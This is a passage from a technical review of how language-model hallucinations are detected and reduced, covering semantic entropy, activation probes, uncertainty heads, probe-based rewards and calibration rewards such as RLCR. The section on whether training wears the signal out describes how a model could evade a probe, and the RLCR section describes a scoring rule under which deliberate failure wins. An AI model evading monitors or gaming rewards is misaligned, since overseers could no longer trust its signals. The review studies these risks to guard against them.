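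Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this continues, sampling will catch a shrinking share of errors. A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

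Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, estimated how often models are both wrong and certain. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again after an introduction that made errors more likely. In one introduction a child asks for help with a school project, and in another a student takes a test on which guessing is better than leaving a blank. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting hallucinations exceeded the threshold for certainty, depending on the model, the introduction and the measure of certainty (semantic entropy or token probabilities).

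This range covers only questions that the model could otherwise answer correctly, asked under introductions chosen to elicit wrong answers, and it leaves out false answers that the model gives consistently. It is therefore not the share of all errors that a sampling detector would miss. The confident errors were not random, however. With semantic entropy as the measure, Mistral's sets of confident errors on trivia questions under the two introductions overlapped by 16%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors.

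### Reasoning and misleading documents

Models that reason step by step may repeat their errors more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights identical in each comparison. Each version answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem match. If five of the eight answers are wrong and four of those agree, the chance is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 60%.

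This chance rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for example from 30% to 49% for the larger model on a set of mathematics problems. Several of the differences could be due to random variation, so the evidence is mainly that all ten were increases. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which most answers were wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. A sampling detector would therefore have fewer errors to find, but each would be harder to catch. Althoubi mainly tested majority voting, not semantic entropy, though both treat agreement as a sign of correctness.

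Token probabilities can also mislead. In the smaller Qwen3 model, more probable answers were more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. Althoubi also cites results by Ding (2026), in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is less certain because it comes from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model version.

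A false document can produce the same misplaced confidence. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had a language model rewrite the passages to include plausible falsehoods. Three models with 7 to 12 billion weights answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one. With the false passage, the models often got nearly all 15 answers wrong.

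Zhou and colleagues then estimated epistemic uncertainty from the raw scores that the network gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

EU = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

The sum runs over the K highest-scoring tokens, and aₖ is the score of each. High scores count as strong evidence and lower the uncertainty. In the paper's example, Qwen2.5-7B answers a question about the US president with "Joe Biden", which was out of date. When given the false claim that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, it repeats the invented name. For the five tokens listed, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.045 without context and 0.033 with the false claim, so the model was more confident in the invented name.

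The same pattern appeared across questions that the models mostly answered correctly without the false passage and mostly got wrong with it. In the most confident parts of the answers, uncertainty stayed low or fell, when ideally it would have risen because the passage contradicted what the model had learned. Zhou and colleagues did not test semantic entropy, and 15 wrong answers need not all be the same. But when a passage supplies one false answer, a model that copies it will usually give answers that form a single group, with an entropy near 0.

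### From detector to filter

Using semantic entropy as a filter requires a threshold, which the method does not supply. Simhi and colleagues chose theirs by minimising the total number of confident hallucinations and correct answers marked uncertain. This rule treats both mistakes as equally serious, which may be acceptable for a trivia quiz but not for a pharmacy. It also requires graded answers, although computing semantic entropy does not.

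An operator can also change what the filter blocks, without changing the detector, by changing the mix of answers used to set the threshold. Simhi and colleagues balanced hallucinations and correct answers because hallucinations were rare at the natural ratio, and the rule then produced a laxer threshold that let through a larger number of confident hallucinations.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* presents semantic entropy as a safety gate that hospitals could readily use. A hospital would have to set the threshold itself or accept its supplier's, and patients and doctors would need to know which errors the gate can miss. Semantic entropy may also be no better at detecting errors in medicine than in other fields. Yona and colleagues cite Savage and others (2025), who found that the best confidence signal for GPT-4 on medical questions had an AUROC of 0.79.

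Farquhar and colleagues suggest three responses to a high score: refuse to answer, warn the user, or search for better evidence. With a threshold of 0.8, a filter that refuses would block the boat's year even if 1934 is correct, and the visitor would not learn that six of the ten samples agreed. A warning would keep the answer, and the system could also show how the samples divided. Answers below the threshold carry no warning, so the visitor can't tell a falsehood that the model always repeats from a fact.

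A search may find the right year, or it may return a page with the wrong one. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model may then repeat the error with confidence, in which case a second entropy check would not flag the new answer.

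## Probes that read a model's internal state, as warnings and as training rewards

Semantic entropy needs about ten extra answers to each question, but a probe can work from a single answer because it reads activations the network already computes for each token. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They targeted these entities rather than whole claims because an entity starts and ends at definite tokens, so a probe can flag it before the sentence ends. In the answer about the boat, it could flag "1934" as soon as the digits appeared.

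### Labels from web search

To train the probes, the researchers needed long answers with the false parts marked. They started with the 2,280 factual prompts in LongFact and added about ten times as many on specialist topics, famous people, academic references and landmark court cases. Every prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, which gives a model more chances to be wrong. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each entity as supported, not supported, or impossible to verify. Unverifiable entities counted as hallucinations, so a real but obscure person could get the same label as an invented one.

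The labels contain a fair number of errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. Obeso and colleagues also inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 729 of them (81%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. Because the same system labelled the long-form test answers, the probes' scores on those answers measure agreement with labels that are sometimes wrong.

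### From activations to a score

The simplest probe gives each token i a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations for that token at one layer, about 95% of the way through the network. The probe learns only the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. This makes sense because in a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. Training starts by raising the score of every token in a false entity, then for the same reason gradually shifts to requiring only one high-scoring token.

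A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights, to the layers below the probe. Unlike the simple probe, the adapters change the computation that produces the text, so this version is a modest architectural change. Penalizing shifts in the model's token probabilities keeps the side effects small. With a medium penalty on Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.89, and GPT-4.1, used as a judge, chose the altered model's answers over the original's 52.8% of the time. Some versions with little or no penalty expressed uncertainty more often, though this evidence is anecdotal.

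The table gives AUROCs for the larger of the two main models, Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' training data included no medical prompts from HealthBench and no mathematics problems from MATH, so these two rows test transfer. It did include some trivia questions. Mathematical solutions have no obvious entities, so each solution's score was the highest score of any token in it. In a separate experiment on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of trivia-trained probes on trivia. The trivia-trained probes transferred less well, scoring about 0.10 below the long-answer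 probes on long answers.

Probes with adapters also scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on long answers from three other models, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B. The simple probe's lead over other methods is less consistent. On Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy did about as well as the simple probe on mathematics (both about 0.85), and token entropy did slightly better on trivia (0.94 against 0.92).

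A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. At a threshold where the probe wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the version with adapters catches 72% of the hallucinated ones in LongFact answers. In an answer with 100 entities, 20 of them hallucinated, it would catch about 14, miss about 6, and wrongly flag about 8 supported ones.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the simple probe with a small multi-layer network, using the same kind of data and Qwen2.5-7B. They report that AUROC on long answers rose from 0.90 to 0.95. However, they give identical figures for AUROC and accuracy to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different measures. At the 10% false-alarm rate, the share of hallucinations caught rose only from 69% to 70%.

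Obeso and colleagues also used the probe as a filter on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Without the filter, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the filter, the software stopped the model and substituted "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Accuracy on the remaining answers went up, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Yona and colleagues had simulated a similar loss for a weaker detector, and Obeso and colleagues themselves call this trade-off impractical.

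The probe's target is also narrower than the word "hallucination" suggests. A sentence can state a false relationship between two real people without containing an invented name. The researchers also did not train the probe to check an answer against a document, though it might still flag the error if the model misread the boat company's leaflet and wrote 10:40.

### How much the text leaves out

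Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured how much Gemma 3 27B's activations reveal about its errors beyond what its words convey. The model answered 75.5% of 7,227 trivia questions correctly. The probability of the answer's tokens predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.76, and the confidence the model stated in words did so with an AUROC of 0.74.

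The researchers then showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether they were correct. Gemma replied yes for 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A probe on the activations at the line break after the answer, which came before the request for a check, predicted this reply with an AUROC of 0.986. Among wrong answers alone, the probe scored 0.958, while the best combination of stated confidence and token probability scored 0.715.

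These very high figures measure how well the activations predict the model's verdict, not how well they predict whether the answer is correct. The verdict is a poor detector because it accepts 98% of correct answers but rejects only 32% of wrong ones. Used as a yes-or-no score, it has an AUROC of 0.65, the average of those two rates.

A better test of hidden knowledge is whether the activations predict which errors the model can correct. Gemma got a second attempt at each question, which raised its accuracy to 79.2%. It changed 856 wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. The activations predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614, while the outward signals (stated confidence and the strength of the yes-or-no verdict) did no better than chance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the activations scored 0.774, against 0.568 for the outward signals. The activations therefore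 contain information about the model's errors that the outward signals lack, but the extra amount was modest for Gemma's own trivia answers.

The model can also act on this information when asked. Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the network's representation of the answer, which removed almost all of its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring only the activations at the line break, in a middle layer, recovered about 74% of that ability.

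It is less clear that the probes in Obeso's study detect a trace of guessing. When one model's probe examined text written by another, its AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. Larger models also made better detectors. These results would be surprising if the main signal were uncertainty in the writing model's internal state, which the reading model could not access. A simpler explanation is that much of the signal comes from the reading model's information about the subject and from features of the text. A model reading its own answer had the same information but had still generated the false claim.

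### Probes that fail on new kinds of question

A probe learns whatever separates the true examples from the false ones in its training data, which may not be truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes separated simple true statements from false ones almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes scored false negated statements above true ones almost every time, with AUROCs near 0. Testing only on simple statements would not have revealed this problem, which disappeared in the middle layers.

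*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) offers a reason for such failures. The researchers forced each probe to rely on as few activations as possible, then compared the activations used for different tasks. These sets were nearly separate, and probes transferred best between tasks whose sets overlapped. This is more consistent with a network having many task-specific signs of correctness than a single universal one.

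How well a probe generalizes depends on its training data, though. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but most failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Training on all the kinds at once gave high scores on all of them, so a general direction did exist, though training on a single kind had not revealed it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that one probe design transferred well between statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, which differ in subject but are similar in form.

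*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and finds that a probe trained on bare factual statements can also perform poorly on chats. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a subtler problem, which arises when the correct answer in the training data is always the one that the model's instructions prescribe. Training then can't separate tracking the truth from tracking the instructions, so the probe will pass any test with the same pattern and fail when the two differ. After labelled examples in which they differed were added, a new probe recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer of the study's main model.

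Much of this research concerns ready-made statements or deliberate lies, not a model's unintentional mistakes, so it doesn't contradict the results on medical answers and mathematics, but it does limit what an operator can infer from those results. A high score on a new type of question is encouraging, but the probe may still fail on another type, and the operator needs labelled examples of that type to find out.

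### Modules that score the model's own answers

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces uncertainty heads, which are larger probes that attach permanently to a model. Each head is a small transformer with about 10 million weights. For each token, it takes the probabilities of the most likely candidates and the attention weights, which record how strongly each part of the network drew on the few tokens just before. It marks the tokens that belong to a claim and combines this information to estimate the chance that the whole claim is a hallucination.

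The researchers trained the heads on biographies written by the model, with GPT-4o labelling the claims, which cost about $100 per model. They measured performance with PR-AUC, which is high when a detector catches many hallucinations and raises few false alarms. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of claims that are unsupported, so the figures below are lower than AUROCs would be.

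For Mistral 7B, the head scored 0.66 on biographies, compared with 0.29 for random guessing and 0.50 for the best untrained method. On film descriptions, which were not in its training data, it scored 0.47, compared with 0.10 for random guessing and 0.27 for the best untrained method. The head beat older trained probes on every subject except landmarks, where it was 0.01 behind. A head for Gemma 2 9B trained only on English biographies beat the untrained methods in Russian, Chinese and German.

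Shelmanov and colleagues compared different inputs for their heads. On held-out biographies, attention and token probabilities gave a PR-AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for hidden states, the activations that most probes use. Heads that used hidden states began to memorise their training data within one to three passes, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of subject-specific information in hidden states. This may partly explain why ordinary probes transfer poorly. Even so, the researchers say that their heads work best on familiar subjects.

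*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, a module with about 5 million weights that reads an entire answer at once. It shrinks the final layer's hidden states and all the attention maps to a fixed size, summarises each separately, and combines the two summaries into a probability that the answer is correct. Because the inputs have a fixed size, scoring takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is. Ghasemabadi and Niu labelled answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions by checking each answer against the known solution.

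Across five models with 1.7 to 20 billion weights, Gnosis had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.97 on mathematics, 0.83 to 0.89 on trivia, and 0.74 to 0.83 on academic questions of a kind it had not trained on. For the smallest model, a probe that read only the final token of the answer scored 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69 on the three tests, while Gnosis scored 0.95, 0.87 and 0.80, so the rest of the answer contains useful evidence. Large external judges sometimes scored higher than Gnosis, although Ghasemabadi and Niu describe it as consistently better. For example, on mathematics answers from gpt-oss-20B, the largest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85.

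Neither system's text generator uses the score. Both teams froze the model, so it writes the same text with or without the module. Ghasemabadi and Niu's term "self-awareness" therefore describes the combined system better than the network that chooses the words. Any benefit comes from software that acts on the score. For instance, Gnosis is nearly as accurate after 40% of an answer as at the end, so an operator could stop a failing attempt early or pass the question to a stronger model.

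Developers have begun to release models that include such modules. *Gaokerena* (Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues, 2026) adds uncertainty heads to two small Persian medical models that run on consumer hardware. The better of the two answers only 53% of questions correctly on a translated medical test, and the developers say neither is ready for clinical use.

### Using probes to reward corrections

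A developer can also use a probe's score to change the generator. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims, using probes to choose which corrections to reward. They started from the long-form prompts by Obeso and colleagues. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to check every entity twice, and kept a verdict only when both checks agreed. An average answer contained about 65 entities, with 42 supported, 15 unsupported and 8 unclear.

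First, a probe locates each entity in the text. A second probe reads the activations across that entity and estimates the chance that it is false. This second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out examples. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the software opens a separate context where the model must choose whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, and then write a short passage that does so. For the boat, the model might give another year or write that it isn't sure of the date.

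Before training, Gemma handled its false claims poorly. Of the claims that Gemini had found false, Gemma maintained 39%, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of its attempted corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions properly withdrew the false part. A model trained only to maximise its success rate would therefore learn to retract everything.

Two more probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, supply the reward by estimating the chance that the passage has resolved the error. An unmodified copy of Gemma also checks that the passage is readable and specific. To stop the model from always retracting, Prasad and colleagues capped the reward at 0.65 for a retraction and 0.95 for a correction, and adjusted the rewards to keep a 60:40 balance between corrections and retractions. Reinforcement learning then made highly rewarded passages more likely. Computing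 the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,000.

### Where the 58% comes from

The published result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. It describes the trained model running with the probes attached, writing 32 candidate passages for each flagged claim and inserting the best one into the answer before continuing. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

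- 10 points come from the changed model, which writes fewer false claims even with the probes switched off.
- 35 points come from placing corrections in the text, because the model then makes fewer errors in what follows.
- 13 points come from the corrections themselves, which fix or withdraw claims that the model has already made.

By the paper's count, the original model wrote an average of 17.5 false entities per answer, and training reduced this to 15.8. With corrections in the text, the number fell to 9.6. The corrections resolved about 3.1 of those, but the model also wrongly withdrew or altered about 0.9 true claims. Subtracting the resolved errors and adding the wrongly changed claims gives a net total of 7.4, 58% below the original model's. Resolved errors still appear in the answer, each followed by a correction.

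| Version | False entities per answer | Reduction, with credit for corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | none |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, corrections kept outside the text | 15.8 | 31% |
| Original model with probes, corrections in the text | 13.0 | about 31% |
| Trained model, corrections in the text | 9.6 | 58% |

The untrained model with probes gets more than half of the full reduction, so much of the benefit comes from interrupting the model at the right places. Training mainly improved the corrections. With corrections in the text, it raised the share of caught errors that the model properly fixed or retracted from about 21% to 58%. Choosing among 32 candidates added little, since a single attempt already reached 56%. The researchers suspect that seeing its own corrections makes the model more careful for the rest of the answer, but have not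 established the mechanism.

The trained model reduced its errors without saying much less. On its own it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with the original's 63.6, and with corrections in the text it made 59.1. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time.

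Training also made the model less useful in a subtler way, because the trained model gave up true claims that the probe flagged by mistake. The original model kept such claims in 29% to 44% of cases, but the trained model almost never did. The reward rules probably taught it to correct or retract whatever the probe flagged, because keeping a claim earned nothing, while a correction could earn up to 0.95 and a retraction up to 0.65. About 85% of the flags were justified, so the model gave up a true claim less than once per answer, but a reader cannot tell a needless retraction from a justified one.

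### Whether training wears the signal out

Training a model against a probe may teach it to evade the probe. The model could alter its activations so that a bad correction resembles a good one, or find phrases that score highly without being right. The score would then keep rising while the answers got no better, and the probe would no longer be useful as a warning.

Prasad and colleagues block the first route by computing rewards from a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The frozen copy reads the passage written by the model in training, and the probe receives only the copy's activations, so changes to the trained model's weights can affect the reward only through the text. To limit misleading text, they use the checks for readability and specificity, and they penalise the model for drifting too far from a recent version of itself. They also leave the probes that find hallucinations out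 of the reward, so training does not directly reward the model for hiding errors from them.

The probes remained useful after training in this experiment. With corrections kept outside the text, the detection probes caught 62% of the original model's false entities and 61% of the trained model's, even though they read the trained model's own activations for the second figure. The reward probes chose equally good corrections whether they read the trained model or the frozen copy. Gemini, whose verdicts were not part of the reward, also judged a growing share of corrections successful during training. That share should have stayed flat if the model had only learned to fool the probes.

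This is good evidence, but only for 360 training steps on one model with 12 billion weights. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might still teach a model to evade the probe, since a frozen copy does not protect against persuasive but false wording. The same Gemini system produced both the training labels and the final grades, so any consistent Gemini errors would go unnoticed, except those the researchers caught in manual checks. In rare cases, repeated corrections also made the rest of an answer break down.

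The study also compared the probes with Gemma's own written judgement. Without any reinforcement learning, Gemma wrote 256 candidate passages for each flagged claim. Choosing among them with the probes resolved nearly 15 percentage points more errors than choosing by Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the network contains a ranking that it cannot put into words. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probes were trained on more than 600,000 graded passages and Gemma had only a prompt. Some of the gap may therefore come from the probes' training in grading, which fine-tuning could also give Gemma.

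## Fine-tuning a model to state its confidence or decline to answer

Fine-tuning can teach a model to express doubt in its own words, so an operator doesn't need a probe or ten extra samples for each question. The hard part is choosing the training examples, because a model should say "I don't know" to the questions it would otherwise get wrong, and those differ between models.

### Labelling a model's own mistakes

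*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) uses a model's own errors to build its fine-tuning examples. The model first answers every question in a training set. The researchers then add "I am sure" to the training example if the model's answer matches the reference, and "I am unsure" if it doesn't. Both kinds of example contain the correct answer. After fine-tuning, the model answers a new question and, when prompted, says whether it is sure. An operator can withhold the answers that the model marks as unsure.

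The researchers tested three early open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights on factual questions from ParaRel and on MMLU. They trained the models on questions from half of the subjects in each set and used the other half to test whether the skill transferred. The tuned models were more accurate on the questions they answered than ordinary fine-tuned models were on all the questions. This comparison favours any system that abstains, because it doesn't count the correct answers that the system withheld.

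Average precision is a fairer measure. It is high when ranking all the answers by confidence puts the correct ones first. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning on this measure in 10 of 12 comparisons. With the largest model, the score on unfamiliar ParaRel subjects rose from 64.1 to 77.3, but with the 7-billion-weight model it fell from 78.1 to 74.6. On familiar ParaRel subjects, the gains were all below half a point. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so part of the improvement may not come from recognising errors.

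A variant sorts the questions without using the reference answers. It samples ten answers to each question and marks as unsure the half of the questions whose answers vary most. It generally scored higher than the original, perhaps because a single correct answer can be a lucky guess.

### New facts and stale labels

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that teaching a model facts it doesn't know can encourage it to hallucinate. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises the result as a tendency to hallucinate that grows with the share of new knowledge in the fine-tuning data.

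The same paper cites two possible explanations. Kang and others (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model is given a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses in its fine-tuning data to other questions it couldn't answer. If those responses stated facts confidently, the model produces a confident guess. Sun and others (2025) found that a newly learned name becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts.

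R-Tuning's standard examples carry some of this risk, since those marked "unsure" include the correct answers to questions the model got wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing these answers with an expression of uncertainty. That avoids teaching new facts, but it trains the model to withhold answers it might have offered tentatively.

A confidence label can go out of date because it is fixed in the training data, while what the model knows changes during training. Suppose a model gets the boat's year wrong, so its training example gives the correct year, 1934, followed by "I am unsure". If the model learns the year from this example, training on the label then teaches it to doubt something it knows. Other training could make the model forget a fact labelled "sure", and training on that label would then teach false confidence. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox.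 Labels made for a small model will also be wrong for a larger one that knows more.

One solution is to make new labels as the model changes. Reinforcement learning does something similar. It scores the confidence the model gives for an answer it has just written, so it needs no stored labels of what the model knows.

### A reward for honest confidence

The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this reward in a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning and its answer, then an analysis of where it might be wrong, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

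R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer.

| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 |
| Wrong answer | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 |

Stating 0.9 instead of 0.3 gains 0.48 if the answer is right and loses 0.72 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

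p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence appears only in the last term, which is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so honest reporting earns the most. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the model earns 0.09 on average by stating 0.3 and −0.27 by stating 0.9. If the chance is 90%, it earns 0.81 on average by stating 0.9 and 0.45 by stating 0.3.

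The first term, p², rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without it, a model could achieve perfect calibration by writing nonsense with a confidence of 0. Under RLCR that strategy earns 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, earns 0.0025 on average.

Some other scoring rules can make deliberate failure score higher than an honest attempt. The logarithmic score, for example, penalises confident errors without limit. If it replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of success scores about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy task in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. Under the logarithmic version, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence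 nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to 0, compared with 34.4% under the Brier version. On realistic questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse, but it was slightly less accurate than standard RLCR.

RLCR needs no threshold, unlike the confidence-target rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, but neither can supply a signal of correctness that the model lacks. The proof also describes the best possible behaviour, which training isn't guaranteed to reach.

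### What RLCR improved

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the necessary ones in a third of cases, one in another third, and neither in the rest. The model therefore had to detect gaps in the evidence as well as in its own knowledge.

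The researchers then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics. To measure expected calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting larger groups more heavily. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. In the table, "ordinary RL" means training with the 1-or-0 reward, and the classifier is a second model of the same size trained to judge the first one's answers.

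| Version | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary RL with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary RL made the model more accurate on HotpotQA, but nearly all its confidence scores lay between 0.9 and 1.0 whatever the answer, so they did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and brought confidence close to the real success rate. On unfamiliar tasks, confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points.

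Discrimination also improved, from chance level to an AUROC of nearly 0.7. That is still weak for a filter. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, filtering at about that AUROC discarded more than half of the correct answers.

On HotpotQA, the average probability of the ordinary RL model's answer tokens ranked its answers better than the confidence it stated. This average had an AUROC of 0.72, above RLCR's 0.69, but a calibration error of 0.36. RLCR's advantage over token probability on that task was therefore its calibration. On the other tasks, RLCR also ranked answers better than token probability, which had an AUROC of only 0.60.

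Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a less favourable result. RLCR was about as accurate as ordinary RL (72.7% against 72.9%), cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67. The separate classifier had the same calibration error and a higher AUROC of 0.78. Outside mathematics, RLCR's AUROC fell to 0.60, but the classifier's fell further, to 0.55.

Damani and colleagues also tried training the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 before RLCR. This raised AUROC on mathematics to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% with plain RLCR to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit learned in the mathematics training.

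The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis did. Asking the ordinary RL model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when it was prompted to skip the analysis, which also cut its token use by more than half.

Rewarding abstention also worked less well. Damani and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for an error. When they told the trained model not to decline and asked for its confidence, calibration error was 0.31 and AUROC was 0.61. The best choice under this reward depends only on whether the model's chance of success is above or below one half, so training does not reward finer distinctions.

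RLCR improved discrimination on HotpotQA less with two other models, raising AUROC from 0.51 to 0.58 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Qwen3-8B. AUROC was higher on the other tasks, reaching 0.65 and 0.71. The main Qwen2.5 model also remained inconsistent on unfamiliar questions. When it gave several incompatible answers to one question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

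### Versions from 2026

In March 2026, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replaced the right-or-wrong signal with a measure of how much the model's answers vary. They sampled several answers to each training question, converted them into numerical representations of meaning, and calculated an entropy from the similarities between them. A separate set of graded answers let them convert each entropy into a probability of error, u*. The model then stated its uncertainty u about an answer it had already written, and its reward was

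R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − u*|)

The answers stay fixed during this training, and the learned weights are stored in a small adapter that an operator can switch on after the model has answered. The training therefore can't make the answers worse, and its labels stay valid.

On trivia and search questions, the entropy version's calibration error fell to 7%, compared with 16% for a reward based on the Brier score alone. The Brier version had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.83 against 0.82. On school mathematics, which neither version had trained on, calibration error was 3% for the entropy version and 33% for the Brier version, while both had an AUROC of 0.67. The new reward therefore improved calibration but not discrimination. The comparison does not include full RLCR, which also rewards correct answers.

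In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (October 2026) asked the model for a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound, and subtracted a penalty from the RLCR reward. For a correct answer, the penalty grows with the gap between the two confidences. For a wrong answer, it grows with the confidence in the reasoning. Honest reporting no longer quite maximises the reward. For example, if both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by stating about 48% confidence in its answer.

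Lee and Lee trained on mathematics and tested on six mathematical sets and six others, including trivia and science.

| Model and method | Mathematics: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary RL | 56.9% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
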